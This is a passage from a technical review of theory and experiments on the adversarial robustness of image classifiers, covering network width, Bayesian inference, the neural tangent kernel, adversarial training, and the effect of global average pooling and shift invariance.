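In the infinite-width limit, the distance to an adversarial example doesn't depend on width for a random network. For trained networks it does, at least at moderate widths. Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks to at least 99% accuracy on the training data, excluding the narrowest eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 because it didn't reach that accuracy in 400 passes. The average ℓ2 distance found by attacks generally increased with width, and for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 it eventually levelled off.

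They also prove an upper limit on the average distance for classifiers that fit noisy training data. This limit rises with the number of parameters, so it allows larger networks to be more robust but doesn't guarantee that they will be.

Networks with eight hidden layers on MNIST were an exception, because the distance at first fell as the width grew. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two, so the narrow ones had more time to move the boundary away from the data. When all the networks trained for seven passes, the distance increased with width throughout. Stopping training at a fixed accuracy can therefore make an effect of training time look like an effect of width.

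The attacks also make the average distances hard to interpret. The researchers tried perturbations up to a size of 2 and recorded a distance of 2 if none worked. The resulting averages aren't bounds in either direction, though the researchers describe them as conservative lower bounds. A successful attack gives a distance that is either exact or too high, while a 2 recorded after a failed attack can be too low. Attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images, and most failures were on the largest networks, which could mean that wide networks are more robust or only that they are harder to attack.

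*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 large vision models and reports that the success rate of attacks falls by 13.4% for each tenfold increase in model size. The attacks include random changes of colour and brightness, masks and image corruptions. None searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial distance.

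## Networks trained by Bayesian inference or in the kernel regime

Attacks on trained networks find adversarial examples at distances of roughly the same order as for random networks, but proving this requires a mathematical description of the trained network. Two kinds of training provide one: Bayesian inference, which keeps the random networks that fit the data, and gradient descent in the kernel regime, where a formula involving the tangent kernel describes a very wide trained network.

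### Bayesian training when a random network supplies the labels

Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over functions, the prior, and conditions it on the training labels to get the posterior. If the prior is defined by a random network, we can sample from the posterior by drawing random networks until one labels every training input correctly.

De Palma and colleagues consider the case where the true labelling also comes from a random network f of the same design. We fix N training inputs, label them with the signs of f, and draw a network g from the posterior. For any property A, such as having a zero in a given ball,

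P(g has A) = Σ P(y) P(f has A | y) = P(f has A),

where the sum runs over all 2^N possible labellings y. Averaged over labellings, g therefore has the same distribution as an untrained network, and the guarantee for the ball applies to it with the same radius and failure probability. The number and position of the training inputs don't matter, and x₀ can be one of them. The averaging step works for any architecture and width.

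The argument covers a single network drawn from the posterior. In practice, Bayesian classifiers average the predictions of many draws, and that average has a different distribution. For a random linear function with N < n training inputs and known output values, the average keeps only the part of the weight vector in the span of the training inputs. The average's decision boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√N from a training input, which is farther than for a single draw, but still about ‖x‖/√n from a new input in a random direction.

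### Testing the premise

Random networks produce labellings unlike those of most classification tasks. Two images of uniform noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because all pixel values are positive. With one hidden ReLU layer, the outputs for two such images then have a correlation of 0.79, and only 21% of pairs get different labels, compared with half of all pairs in a task with two equally common classes. Only about 10% of these networks give each label to between 40% and 60% of the images, and with ten hidden layers only 6% do. Subtracting the average pixel value from the images raises the one-layer share from 10% to 29%.

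This mismatch alone has a limited effect. Restricting the average to labellings with total prior probability q raises the failure probability from δ to at most δ/q. Requiring balanced labels in the one-layer example therefore raises the failure probability by at most a factor of ten, which we can offset with a radius ten times smaller. More generally, if no labelling is more than R times as likely in reality as under the random network, the failure probability is at most Rδ.

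For one fixed dataset, R is 1/P(y). Even a typical labelling of thousands of images has a tiny probability under the random network, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. Even a tighter bound could not rule out nearby boundaries for every dataset, because nearly identical training inputs with opposite labels force a boundary between them. Such datasets hardly affect the average over labellings, since a random ReLU network gives opposite labels to two inputs of equal length at an angle of 0.01 radians to each other with probability about 0.3%.

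De Palma and colleagues conjecture that a guarantee for trained networks will require labels that look "typical" for the random network. The averaging argument supports a version of this, because by Markov's inequality the labellings with a failure probability above 10δ have a total probability of at most 10%. But the argument gives no way to check whether a particular dataset has one of these labellings.

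### Guarantees for one dataset

A Gaussian process allows a direct calculation for fixed data. Let X be the list of training inputs and Y the list of their labels, treated as exact output values. The posterior is again a Gaussian process, with

- mean μ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, and
- covariance K(x, y) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, y).

The mean is no longer zero, so the theorem for the ball doesn't apply. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* instead bounds the probability that, somewhere in a box around x₀, the output falls by more than a. The bound is exp(−η²/(2v)), where v is the largest variance of the change in output within the box, and η is a minus both the largest drop in the mean and Dudley's bound on the expected maximum fluctuation. The bound holds only if η is positive.

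The paper applies this to a Gaussian process trained on 1,000 MNIST images, using the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers. In the worst case, the computation needed to find tight constants grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the paper perturbs only one small patch of the image. Each pixel in the patch changes by at most 0.05 or 0.15. The guarantees are exact for the Gaussian process but only approximate for a finite network.

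The paper also tests the common defence of rejecting inputs with high posterior variance. The highest variance near a test image, relative to the variance at the image itself, rose with more training data but fell quickly with more layers. This suggests the defence works less well for deep networks.

### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks?

Some researchers have made a much stronger claim, that Bayesian networks resist attacks without special training. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists earlier experiments in which these networks appeared more robust to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. To explain this, Carbone and colleagues (2020) argued theoretically that, with unlimited data, the gradients of the individual posterior networks cancel on average, even if each network is vulnerable by itself.

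In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind several such claims and found errors that weakened the attacks. The code for the main experiments on MNIST averaged the gradients of individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction. It also twice applied the softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities. Very large outputs made many gradients round to zero. The table gives accuracy on attacked MNIST images before and after Feng and colleagues fixed these errors.

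| Inference method | One-step attack, reported | One-step attack, corrected | 40-step attack, reported | 40-step attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the exact posterior if it runs long enough, so crude approximation doesn't fully explain the failure.

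Feng and colleagues also trained new convolutional and residual networks with four Bayesian methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 40-step attack reduced the accuracy of every Bayesian network to below 7%, and that of ordinary networks to between 0.4% and 8%. The two groups didn't differ significantly under smaller perturbations either.

Rejecting uncertain inputs didn't solve the problem. On a set of images, half clean and half attacked, a perfect detector would score 87.5% on the paper's measure, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Under the strongest attack, scores ranged from 17.5% to 60%, and only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST did better than random rejection.

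These results are consistent with the averaging argument, which implies only that distances to the boundary are like those of a random network. The perturbation of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST is about 30 times the median ℓ∞ distance from a typical digit to the boundary of a random linear classifier, and the one on CIFAR-10 is about four times the corresponding distance. But the results do weaken De Palma and colleagues' suggestion that gradient descent finds less robust networks than Bayesian inference, which they support partly by citing Carbone and colleagues' experiments. Feng and colleagues accept the theory for unlimited data but doubt that it explains experimental results.

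### The tangent kernel and why weights barely move

Gradient descent on a very wide network can also leave a kernel description intact. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = √(2/m) [a₁ relu(w₁·x) + … + aₘ relu(wₘ·x)],

where all weights start as independent standard Gaussians and ‖x‖ = 1. Apart from the scale of the input, this is the random network from the first section.

The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is only of order 1/√m, but there are so many weights that the squared derivatives add up to about 2. The weight vector therefore has to move only 1/√2, or about 0.71, to raise the output at x by 1. Each output weight changes by about 1/(2√m), or 0.005 when m = 10,000, although its typical size is 1. Changes this small hardly affect the derivatives, so the output stays almost linear in the weights throughout training.

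The tangent kernel Θ(x, y) is the dot product of the output's weight gradients at x and y. For inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, its infinite-width limit is

Θ(x, y) = Ψ(cos θ) + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

The first term comes from the output weights and equals K(x, y). The second comes from the hidden weights.

Suppose we train on N examples with squared loss and infinitely small steps. The output changes at the rate

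d f_t(x)/dt = −(1/N) Θ(x, X) (f_t(X) − Y).

If Θ stays fixed and the output starts at zero, the solution is

f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−tΘ(X, X)/N)) Y.

As t grows, the exponential term goes to zero, leaving Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y. This is the minimum-norm interpolant, which has the smallest kernel norm of all functions that fit every label exactly. It has the same form as the Bayesian posterior mean, with Θ in place of K. Training only the output weights gives exactly the posterior mean.

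We can make the output start at zero by subtracting two copies of the network that have identical starting weights. In the infinite-width limit, the only randomness in the trained function then comes from the data. Without this step, the trained function is still a Gaussian process over draws of the weights, but its mean isn't zero. De Palma and colleagues' existing theorem doesn't cover these networks, but they expect that someone can prove a similar guarantee for them.

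The tangent kernel is also less smooth than K. For small angles, K ≈ 1 − θ²/2, while Θ ≈ 2 − θ/π. The trained function is a weighted sum of copies of Θ centred on the training inputs, so it can have a sharp point at each one.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* gives an error bound for finite networks that holds at all training times and for every input in a bounded region, as an adversarial guarantee requires. The bound applies to fully connected ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers and a large enough width relative to the number of examples. It is of order m^(−1/12), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width, so halving it requires a network about 4,000 times as wide.

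### Attacks computed without the network's weights

The formula for f_t also gives the gradient an attacker needs. For a label y of 1 or −1, the one-step ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves x to

x − yε sign(∇f_t(x)).

Computing an adversarial attack from the neural tangent kernel requires the architecture, the training data and the training time, but not the trained weights. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested such attacks on wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate. The tasks were MNIST and telling cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10. The kernel's gradients stayed closely aligned with the networks' gradients throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks, eventually to 0%.

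These experiments support transfer for wide networks close to the kernel regime but do not prove it. If the result holds more widely, keeping the weights secret offers little protection against an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data.

Tsilivis and Kempe also split the trained function into features, one for each eigenvector of Θ(X, X). By time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt/N) of a feature with eigenvalue λ. If one feature's eigenvalue is 100 times another's, the network has learned about 4.5% of the feature with the smaller eigenvalue when it has learned 99% of the other. For both fully connected and convolutional kernels, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well but failed under tiny perturbations.

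In ordinary training, the network therefore learns mostly robust features first and fragile ones later, which suggests stopping early. Deleting the fragile features didn't work, however, because the remaining features couldn't give a classifier that was both robust and reasonably accurate.

### Early stopping and exact fitting

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, from April 2026, proves that early stopping can be optimal in a regression problem. The training labels are Y = f*(X) + noise, and the inputs are spread over the n-dimensional unit cube with a density bounded above and below. The adversarial risk of an estimate f̂ is the average, over training sets and test inputs X, of

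max (f̂(x′) − f*(X))², over all x′ within Euclidean distance r of X.

The paper assumes that f* lies in a Sobolev space of smoothness s, which roughly means that its first s derivatives have finite mean square. Up to constants, the best worst-case risk that any method can achieve is then

r^(2 min(1, s)) + N^(−2s/(2s + n)).

The first term remains even if we know f* perfectly, because f* changes within the ball. The second is the usual error in estimating f* from N noisy examples.

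Fully connected ReLU networks in the kernel regime attain this rate if s > n/2 and training stops at time N^((n+1)/(2s+n)), which is about N^0.52 for ten input variables and s = 5.5. The smoothness requirement is very strong for images, since at n = 3,072 the target function needs more than 1,536 derivatives.

If training continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly, the risk is at least a constant times ln(N rⁿ), which diverges if N rⁿ does. From a typical test input, the adversary can reach roughly k = N rⁿ training inputs, ignoring a factor that depends on n, and at each of them the network reproduces the noise in the label. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the largest squared error among k points is about 2σ² ln k, or 14σ² for a thousand points and 28σ² for a million. The same argument applies to any function that fits the labels exactly, so the vulnerability isn't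 specific to the tangent kernel. The paper proves that the bound already holds at any training time after N^(1+6/n), which is N^1.6 for ten variables.

A predictor can perform well on average and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. An earlier result shows that adding a narrow spike to the kernel lets the predictor fit noisy labels while its ordinary risk still goes to zero. A random test input rarely lands on one of the resulting spikes in the predictor, but an adversary can look for them, and the paper proves that the adversarial risk diverges.

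The result has little bearing on small colour images, for which n = 3072. At r = 0.5, N rⁿ is greater than 1 only if N exceeds 2³⁰⁷², so an adversary almost never has a training image within reach. The paper treats n as fixed and leaves open the case where n grows.

Its experiments use one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a ten-variable diabetes dataset. In all three, the adversarial risk fell and then rose during training. It rose drastically in one dimension and levelled off at a high value in the other two cases. The same pattern appeared at r = 0, where there is no adversary, so part of the harm is ordinary overfitting.

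### Long adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second way to overfit. Test robustness often improves at first and then declines, even though training still uses adversarial examples. In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) derived an explanation from the tangent kernel.

One form of adversarial training replaces the usual limit on perturbation size with a search that follows the gradient for a fixed time S at a rate ηᵢ for example i. Let gᵢ be the squared length of the output's gradient at that input. To first order, the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ grows during the search at gᵢηᵢ times its current size, so it ends up exp(gᵢηᵢS) times as large. The network then trains on this enlarged error.

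For squared loss and an output that starts at zero, the trained function is

f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θ(X, X) D(t))) Y,

where D(t) is a diagonal matrix. Its i-th entry is the integral of exp(gᵢηᵢS) from 0 to t. In ordinary training with the loss summed over examples, every entry would simply be t. Adversarial training therefore gives each example its own clock, and the clocks of examples with larger gradients or stronger attacks run faster.

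As training continues, all the clocks go to infinity and the exponential term goes to zero. The network converges to the same interpolant as it would without adversarial training, so it loses any robustness it gained earlier. Fu and Wang call this degeneration.

In the infinite-width limit, gᵢ depends only on the length of the input. If all inputs have the same length and the search is equally strong for each, adversarial training speeds up learning equally on every example. It then produces the same functions as ordinary training, but sooner. In this model, any lasting difference between the two must come from differences between examples.

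Fu and Wang prove that a wide network follows its linearised version up to any fixed training time. The proof covers fully connected networks with twice-differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU. Their infinite-time result applies only to the linearised network, with squared loss and small perturbations. The proof also takes the input dimension n to infinity. This helps because the input's length grows like √n while the perturbation's length stays constant, so the perturbation can change the output without changing the tangent kernel.

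To test whether the entries of D matter, Fu and Wang built Adv-NTK, which treats them as adjustable parameters. They constructed the kernel from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and chose the entries of D that minimised the loss on attacked versions of another 2,000. The table gives ten-class test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Tangent kernel, ordinary training | Adv-NTK |
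|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.1% | 1.7% | 23.5% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

Adjusting the clocks greatly improves robustness in most cases. The comparison with finite networks is less informative. Adversarial training evidently failed for the deepest ones, whose 10% accuracy is no better than random guessing. The finite networks' figures also come from the end of training, and Fu and Wang report that the best finite network during training beat Adv-NTK. They suggest that nonlinear effects outside the kernel theory provide the extra robustness. The experiment shows that some choice of clocks gives a more robust function, but it does not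 show that ordinary adversarial training would produce that choice.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the search for adversarial inputs altogether. A kernel model is linear in a set of features φ(x), which may be infinite in number, and they let the adversary perturb those features directly. If the perturbation has size at most δ, the worst squared error is exactly

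(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the kernel norm of f. This also bounds the worst error over all inputs within kernel distance δ of x. The method works for any kernel, but how much protection a given δ provides depends on the kernel's smoothness. For inputs of length 1 and δ = 0.1, the one-layer kernel K allows the input to turn by about 0.1 radians, while the tangent kernel allows only about 0.016.

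### Vulnerability left over from the random start

A network in the kernel regime stays close to its random starting point, so it may also keep the vulnerability of a random network. For the one-layer network above, with inputs of length 1, the initial output has a typical size of 1 and the input gradient has a length of about √n, so the decision boundary is about 1/√n away. If training moves the hidden weights by a total distance R, it changes the gradient by at most about R, apart from the effect of neurons that switch on or off, which is small in a wide network. If R is much smaller than √n, most of the original gradient remains, and a small step along it can still change the label.

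Wang and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training*, for networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Fu and Wang object that the theorem makes the unrealistic assumption that inputs lie on the unit sphere. This assumption matters less than it seems for ReLU networks without biases, because rescaling an input doesn't change the label the network assigns it.

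The assumption that the weights stay close to their starting values is more restrictive. For N perpendicular inputs of length 1 with labels 1 and −1, the hidden-layer part of the tangent kernel is the identity matrix, so the weights must move by a total of about √N to fit the labels. This is much less than √n only when there are far fewer training examples than input dimensions, n. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, since it has 50,000 training images and 3,072 input dimensions.

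This leftover gradient comes from the network's random initial function. Subtracting the outputs of two copies of the network that are identical at initialization removes it, so any remaining vulnerability must come from the learned function.

The learned function's robustness depends on which weights we train. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compared two models that fit their training data exactly. They proved that a random-feature model, which trains only the output weights, isn't robust, however many features it has. The tangent-kernel model of a two-layer network can be robust once it has enough parameters, roughly the number of examples times the input dimension. The tangent-kernel result requires an even activation (σ(−t) = σ(t)), so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks in De Palma and colleagues' guarantee.

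## Whether pooling makes networks less robust

Many modern image classifiers end with global average pooling. Theoretical results seem to disagree about what this does to robustness:

- For random networks, the distance that De Palma and colleagues guarantee shrinks by a factor of √N₀ if the network pools all N₀ positions into one. For a 32×32 image, this factor is 32.
- Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that average pooling shortens a random network's input gradient, and they expect this to make the network more robust.
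- Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, prove that for one pair of training images, global average pooling brings the decision boundary of an infinitely wide trained network closer by a factor of √N₀.

These results only appear to conflict. They concern three different quantities: a lower bound that holds for every image, the length of a gradient, and the exact distance for two particular images.

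### Why a shorter gradient doesn't settle the question

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend their path count to networks with average pooling over non-overlapping blocks. A random weight and its ReLU together contribute a factor of 1/(in-degree) to the gradient's average squared length. Averaging over a block of a positions uses fixed weights of 1/a, which contribute 1/a² instead of 1/a. With blocks of sizes a₁, …, aₖ, the average squared length is therefore

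1 / (a₁ a₂ … aₖ).

Each 2×2 pooling layer halves the gradient's length. If average pooling alone reduces the image to a single position, the length falls by a factor of √N₀, which cancels the growth of vulnerability with image size.

But pooling also changes the size of the output. Summing over each block instead of averaging, as in De Palma and colleagues' definition, multiplies the output of a ReLU network without biases by a and changes no labels. Yet summing makes the gradient √a times longer than without pooling, whereas averaging makes it √a times shorter. So we can't tell from the gradient's length alone whether pooling helps.

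The first-order distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, is the same whether pooling sums or averages. If the values in a block are uncorrelated, averaging shrinks the output as much as the gradient, so the distance doesn't change. If they are positively correlated, the output shrinks less and the distance grows. After enough ReLU layers, and with equal variance at all positions, the correlations are at least 1/π. A 2×2 average then keeps at least 70% of the output's standard deviation and halves the gradient, so the typical first-order distance grows by a factor of at least 1.4. For global pooling over 1,024 positions, the same estimate gives a factor of at least 18, although the network may not stay linear over that distance.

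In a random network, average pooling probably moves the decision boundary away from ordinary images, even though it weakens the guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every image, including those with nearly all their signal in a few pixels. De Palma and colleagues' attacks don't test global pooling, because none of their four architectures uses it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested their prediction on CIFAR-10 by training 20 networks of each of three types, which used 2×2 average pooling, 2×2 max pooling or a stride of 2 after every second convolution. Accuracy was similar for all three, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. But the advantage was smaller than predicted, and their gradients were about ten times longer after training than at initialisation. This is probably because training has to make the outputs large enough to fit the labels, which undoes the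 shrinkage from averaging. All the networks also ended with global average pooling, so the experiment only compares ways of shrinking the image before that point.

### Two images with a single dot

Singla and colleagues study shift-invariant classifiers, which give the same label to every shifted copy of an image. Pixels shifted past one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Convolutions that wrap around in this way, followed by global average pooling, make a network exactly shift-invariant.

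Their first theorem is about linear classifiers on images with d pixels and one channel. If we average w·x over all d shifts of x, we get

(sum of the entries of w) × (sum of the entries of x) / d.

A shift-invariant linear classifier must put all shifts of an image on the same side of its boundary, so their average falls on that side too. This average is a uniform image with the original's mean brightness, so the classifier can use only mean brightness. It can separate two classes only if every image in one has a higher mean brightness than every image in the other. Giving all pixels equal weight produces the widest gap between the classes, which is √d times the smallest difference in mean brightness between them, where d is the number of pixels.

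Their main example has two training images. One shows a white dot, a single pixel of value 1, on a grey background of zeros. The other shows a black dot of value −1 in the same place. The Euclidean distance between the images is 2, so an unrestricted linear classifier can place its boundary at a distance of 1 from each. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the mean brightness, which is 1/d for one image and −1/d for the other, where d is the number of pixels. Its boundary is therefore only 1/√d from each image. For a 32×32 image, this is 1/32, or 0.031. Darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by 1/1,024, about an eighth of one 8-bit step, is enough to reach the boundary.

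The distance shrinks as the image gets larger because the dot covers a smaller share of it. If two classes of photographs differed in mean brightness by a fixed amount, the distance would instead grow like √d.

Their second theorem extends the example to infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime. The training inputs are x and −x, with labels 1 and −1. The trained function is the minimum-norm interpolant. Its value at an input z is proportional to Θ(z, x) − Θ(z, −x), where Θ is the tangent kernel.

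- **Fully connected network.** With one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, the nonlinear parts of the two kernels cancel and leave 2z·x. The boundary is the flat surface at right angles to x, at a distance of ‖x‖ = 1 from the dot image.
- **Convolutional network with global average pooling.** With one convolutional ReLU layer and no biases, the tangent kernel is the average of Θ(zᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of a patch zᵢ from one image and a patch xⱼ from the other. For patches of q pixels, the difference becomes (2q/d²) × (sum of z) × (sum of x). The boundary consists of all images with mean brightness zero, at a distance of 1/√d from the dot image.

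The result for the pooled network requires x to have a nonzero mean. Otherwise its kernel can't tell x from −x at all.

Singla and colleagues also trained finite networks on the two images. Attacks on the fully connected network needed perturbations of length close to 1, and attacks on the pooled convolutional network needed about 1/√d, even though these networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

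Shift invariance alone doesn't force the boundary to be this close. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum of an image's largest and smallest pixel values is shift-invariant and labels both images correctly. To change the label of the white dot, an adversary has to lower the dot by ½ and some other pixel by ½, a distance of 0.71 at every image size. No shift-invariant classifier can do better, since a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 apart. Invariance therefore reduces the achievable distance by a factor of √2 in this example, and the rest of the reduction comes from relying on the average.

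### Why the same factor appears twice

The factor of 32 has the same origin in the random-network bound and in the dot example. The worst case for pooling in De Palma and colleagues' proof has uncorrelated values and a perturbation that affects all positions equally. The dot example fits this description, with a dot on a background of zeros and a uniform change in brightness.

We can check this in a wide random network with 1×1 patches, one ReLU layer, global sum pooling and no biases. Let A be its output for the white dot. If we darken every pixel by t, the output becomes

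(1 − t)A + (d − 1)tB,

where B is an independent Gaussian with the same variance as A. In half of all networks, A and B have opposite signs, and the label flips at a distance of about |A/B|/√d. For small r, the probability of a flip within distance r is about r√d/π. The proof for the segment, with M = √d, bounds this probability by about 2r√d/π. The bound is within a factor of two of the exact value, so M = 32 is not an artefact of the proof for this image and this direction. If the network flattened its positions instead of pooling them, the typical distance in the same direction would be about 1.

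The match is therefore more than suggestive, but it has two limits. First, an adversary who can see a random network's weights doesn't need pooling, because even the flattened network typically has a boundary about 1/√d from the dot, in a direction that depends on the weights. The trained fully connected network in Singla and colleagues' theorem has no such nearby boundary, which is why pooling reduces its robustness so much. Second, the dot is an extreme image. The cosine of the angle between an image and a uniformly bright one is 1/32 for the dot but 0.87 for an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1, so neither result implies that pooling makes photographs 32 times easier to attack.

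### Shift invariance and robustness on real data

Singla and colleagues then compared networks on five image datasets. They measured shift invariance by consistency, the percentage of cases in which a network's label stays the same when the image shifts.

| Dataset | Less shift-invariant networks | More shift-invariant networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | fully connected, 16–21% | convolutional with global average pooling, 100% |
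| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, 35%; a sparse fully connected network, 29% | five residual networks, above 75% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 78% | other convolutional networks, above 85% |
| ImageNet, with larger pretraining set | two vision transformers, 78% and 84% | two residual networks, 87% and 88% |

In every row, the less shift-invariant networks were more robust. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, residual networks were much more accurate than fully connected ones on clean images but less accurate under attack, especially for large perturbations.

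Most of these comparisons change many things at once. Fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks differ in depth, weight sharing and normalisation as well as in shift invariance. The less shift-invariant networks were also less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy was similar, but the attack used only ten steps and one random start, so it may have missed some adversarial examples.

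The ImageNet results are weak evidence about global pooling in particular. AlexNet and the VGG networks all flatten their last convolutional layer instead of pooling it to one position, but the VGG networks were less robust. Singla and colleagues use VGG networks without batch normalisation to argue that normalisation doesn't explain AlexNet's advantage, and the same reasoning applies to global pooling.

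The best-controlled experiment uses MNIST and a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With more wrap-around padding, the filters fit in more positions, up to about 800, and the network averages over them. The number of weights stays the same. Consistency rose from 18% without padding to 98% with the most padding, and robustness fell. However, padding increases both invariance and the amount of averaging, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

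Singla and colleagues also built synthetic datasets with 2,000-dimensional inputs. The table gives the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example, where k sets the size of the dataset.

| Data | k | Fully connected | Shift-invariant convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perpendicular vectors | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random perpendicular vectors | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
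| Sine and cosine waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

For the waves, one class has odd frequencies and the other has even ones. The shift-invariant network was two to three times as robust as the fully connected one. Every wave has a mean of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the classes, and the network must have used something other than mean brightness. Shifting a wave gives a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so invariance adds no new dimensions to the data, whereas the shifts of a random vector span all 2,000 dimensions.

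Singla and colleagues tested whether dimension itself matters by giving all the vectors in each class a shared component, which widens the gap between the classes without lowering the dimension. As this component grew from 0 to 0.3, the fully connected network's distance rose from 0.060 to 0.170 for k = 200 and from 0.106 to 0.181 for k = 50. The size of the gap therefore predicted robustness better than the dimension did. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when it narrows the gap between classes. Whether it narrows the gap depends on the set of photographs.

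### Feature-map size before pooling

The random-network bound depends only on the number of positions before and after pooling. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, asked whether the size of the image-shaped layer, or feature map, just before global pooling also matters.

They consider random noise that changes each of the map's H×W values independently, by an amount between a and b with mean zero. For average pooling, they prove that the pooled value changes by γ or more with probability at most

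2 exp(−2HWγ²/(b − a)²).

A larger map therefore gives more protection, because independent changes cancel. For max pooling, their bound is

(b − a)√(ln √(2HW)) / γ,

which grows with the map. They take this as a sign that large maps suit average pooling but not max pooling.

The theory is weaker than it looks. An adversary can push all the values in the same direction, as in the dot example, and then averaging does not cancel the changes. The bound for max pooling also provides no information, because the pooled value can never change by more than b − a, and for every γ up to that size the bound exceeds 1 once the map is 2×2 or larger.

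The experiments are more useful. Xu and colleagues adversarially trained versions of an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, using different strides to vary the feature map size. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255.

| Map before pooling | Average, clean | Average, attacked | Max, clean | Max, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 78.5% | 49.1% | 79.4% | 47.3% |
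| 4×4 (standard) | 82.6% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| 8×8 | 84.1% | 55.4% | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| 16×16 | 82.7% | 55.0% | 78.6% | 50.2% |

With average pooling, enlarging the map from 4×4 to 8×8 improved accuracy under attack by 1.9 percentage points. Part of this gain reflects better accuracy on clean images, since smaller strides also let the network process more detail. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the gain was 1.5 points. These results don't fit a simple rule that averaging over more positions makes a network less robust. But every network in the table pools to a single position, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform without global pooling.

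The benefit of larger maps did not carry over reliably to larger images. On 128×128 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, reducing the first stride to enlarge the map lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under attack slightly, from 47.1% to 46.9%. Average pooling still did better than max pooling on these images, with 47.1% against 41.2% at the original map size.

### Average pooling, max pooling and strides

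Other experiments favour average pooling over max pooling. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an attack on MNIST changed which position held the largest value in 41% of cases in the first max-pooling layer and 18% in the second. Replacing max pooling with average pooling made the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks more robust. This may be because an adversary can change the output of max pooling by altering a single position, while average pooling spreads that change over the whole block.

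Strided convolutions may make networks even less robust than max-pooling does. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) replaced the max-pooling layers of CIFAR-10 networks with strided convolutions and ReLUs, and accuracy under attack fell. The experiment used only a single-step attack, which can miss a nearby adversarial example when the gradient is misleading.

Later evidence on shift invariance is indirect, but it suggests that invariance and robustness can improve together. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) introduced a pooling layer that removes high frequencies before shrinking the image, to make adversarial training more reliable. Shifting the image changed the predictions of networks with this layer less often than those of networks with layers designed specifically for shift invariance. The layer changes how the network shrinks the image at intermediate stages, so this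 result does not test the effect of global average pooling either.

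## What the limit misses when a network learns features

The Gaussian process and the neural tangent kernel both describe networks whose features, the values computed by their hidden layers, do not change during training. Practical image classifiers learn their features, so training can make them more or less vulnerable to adversarial attacks in ways neither description covers.

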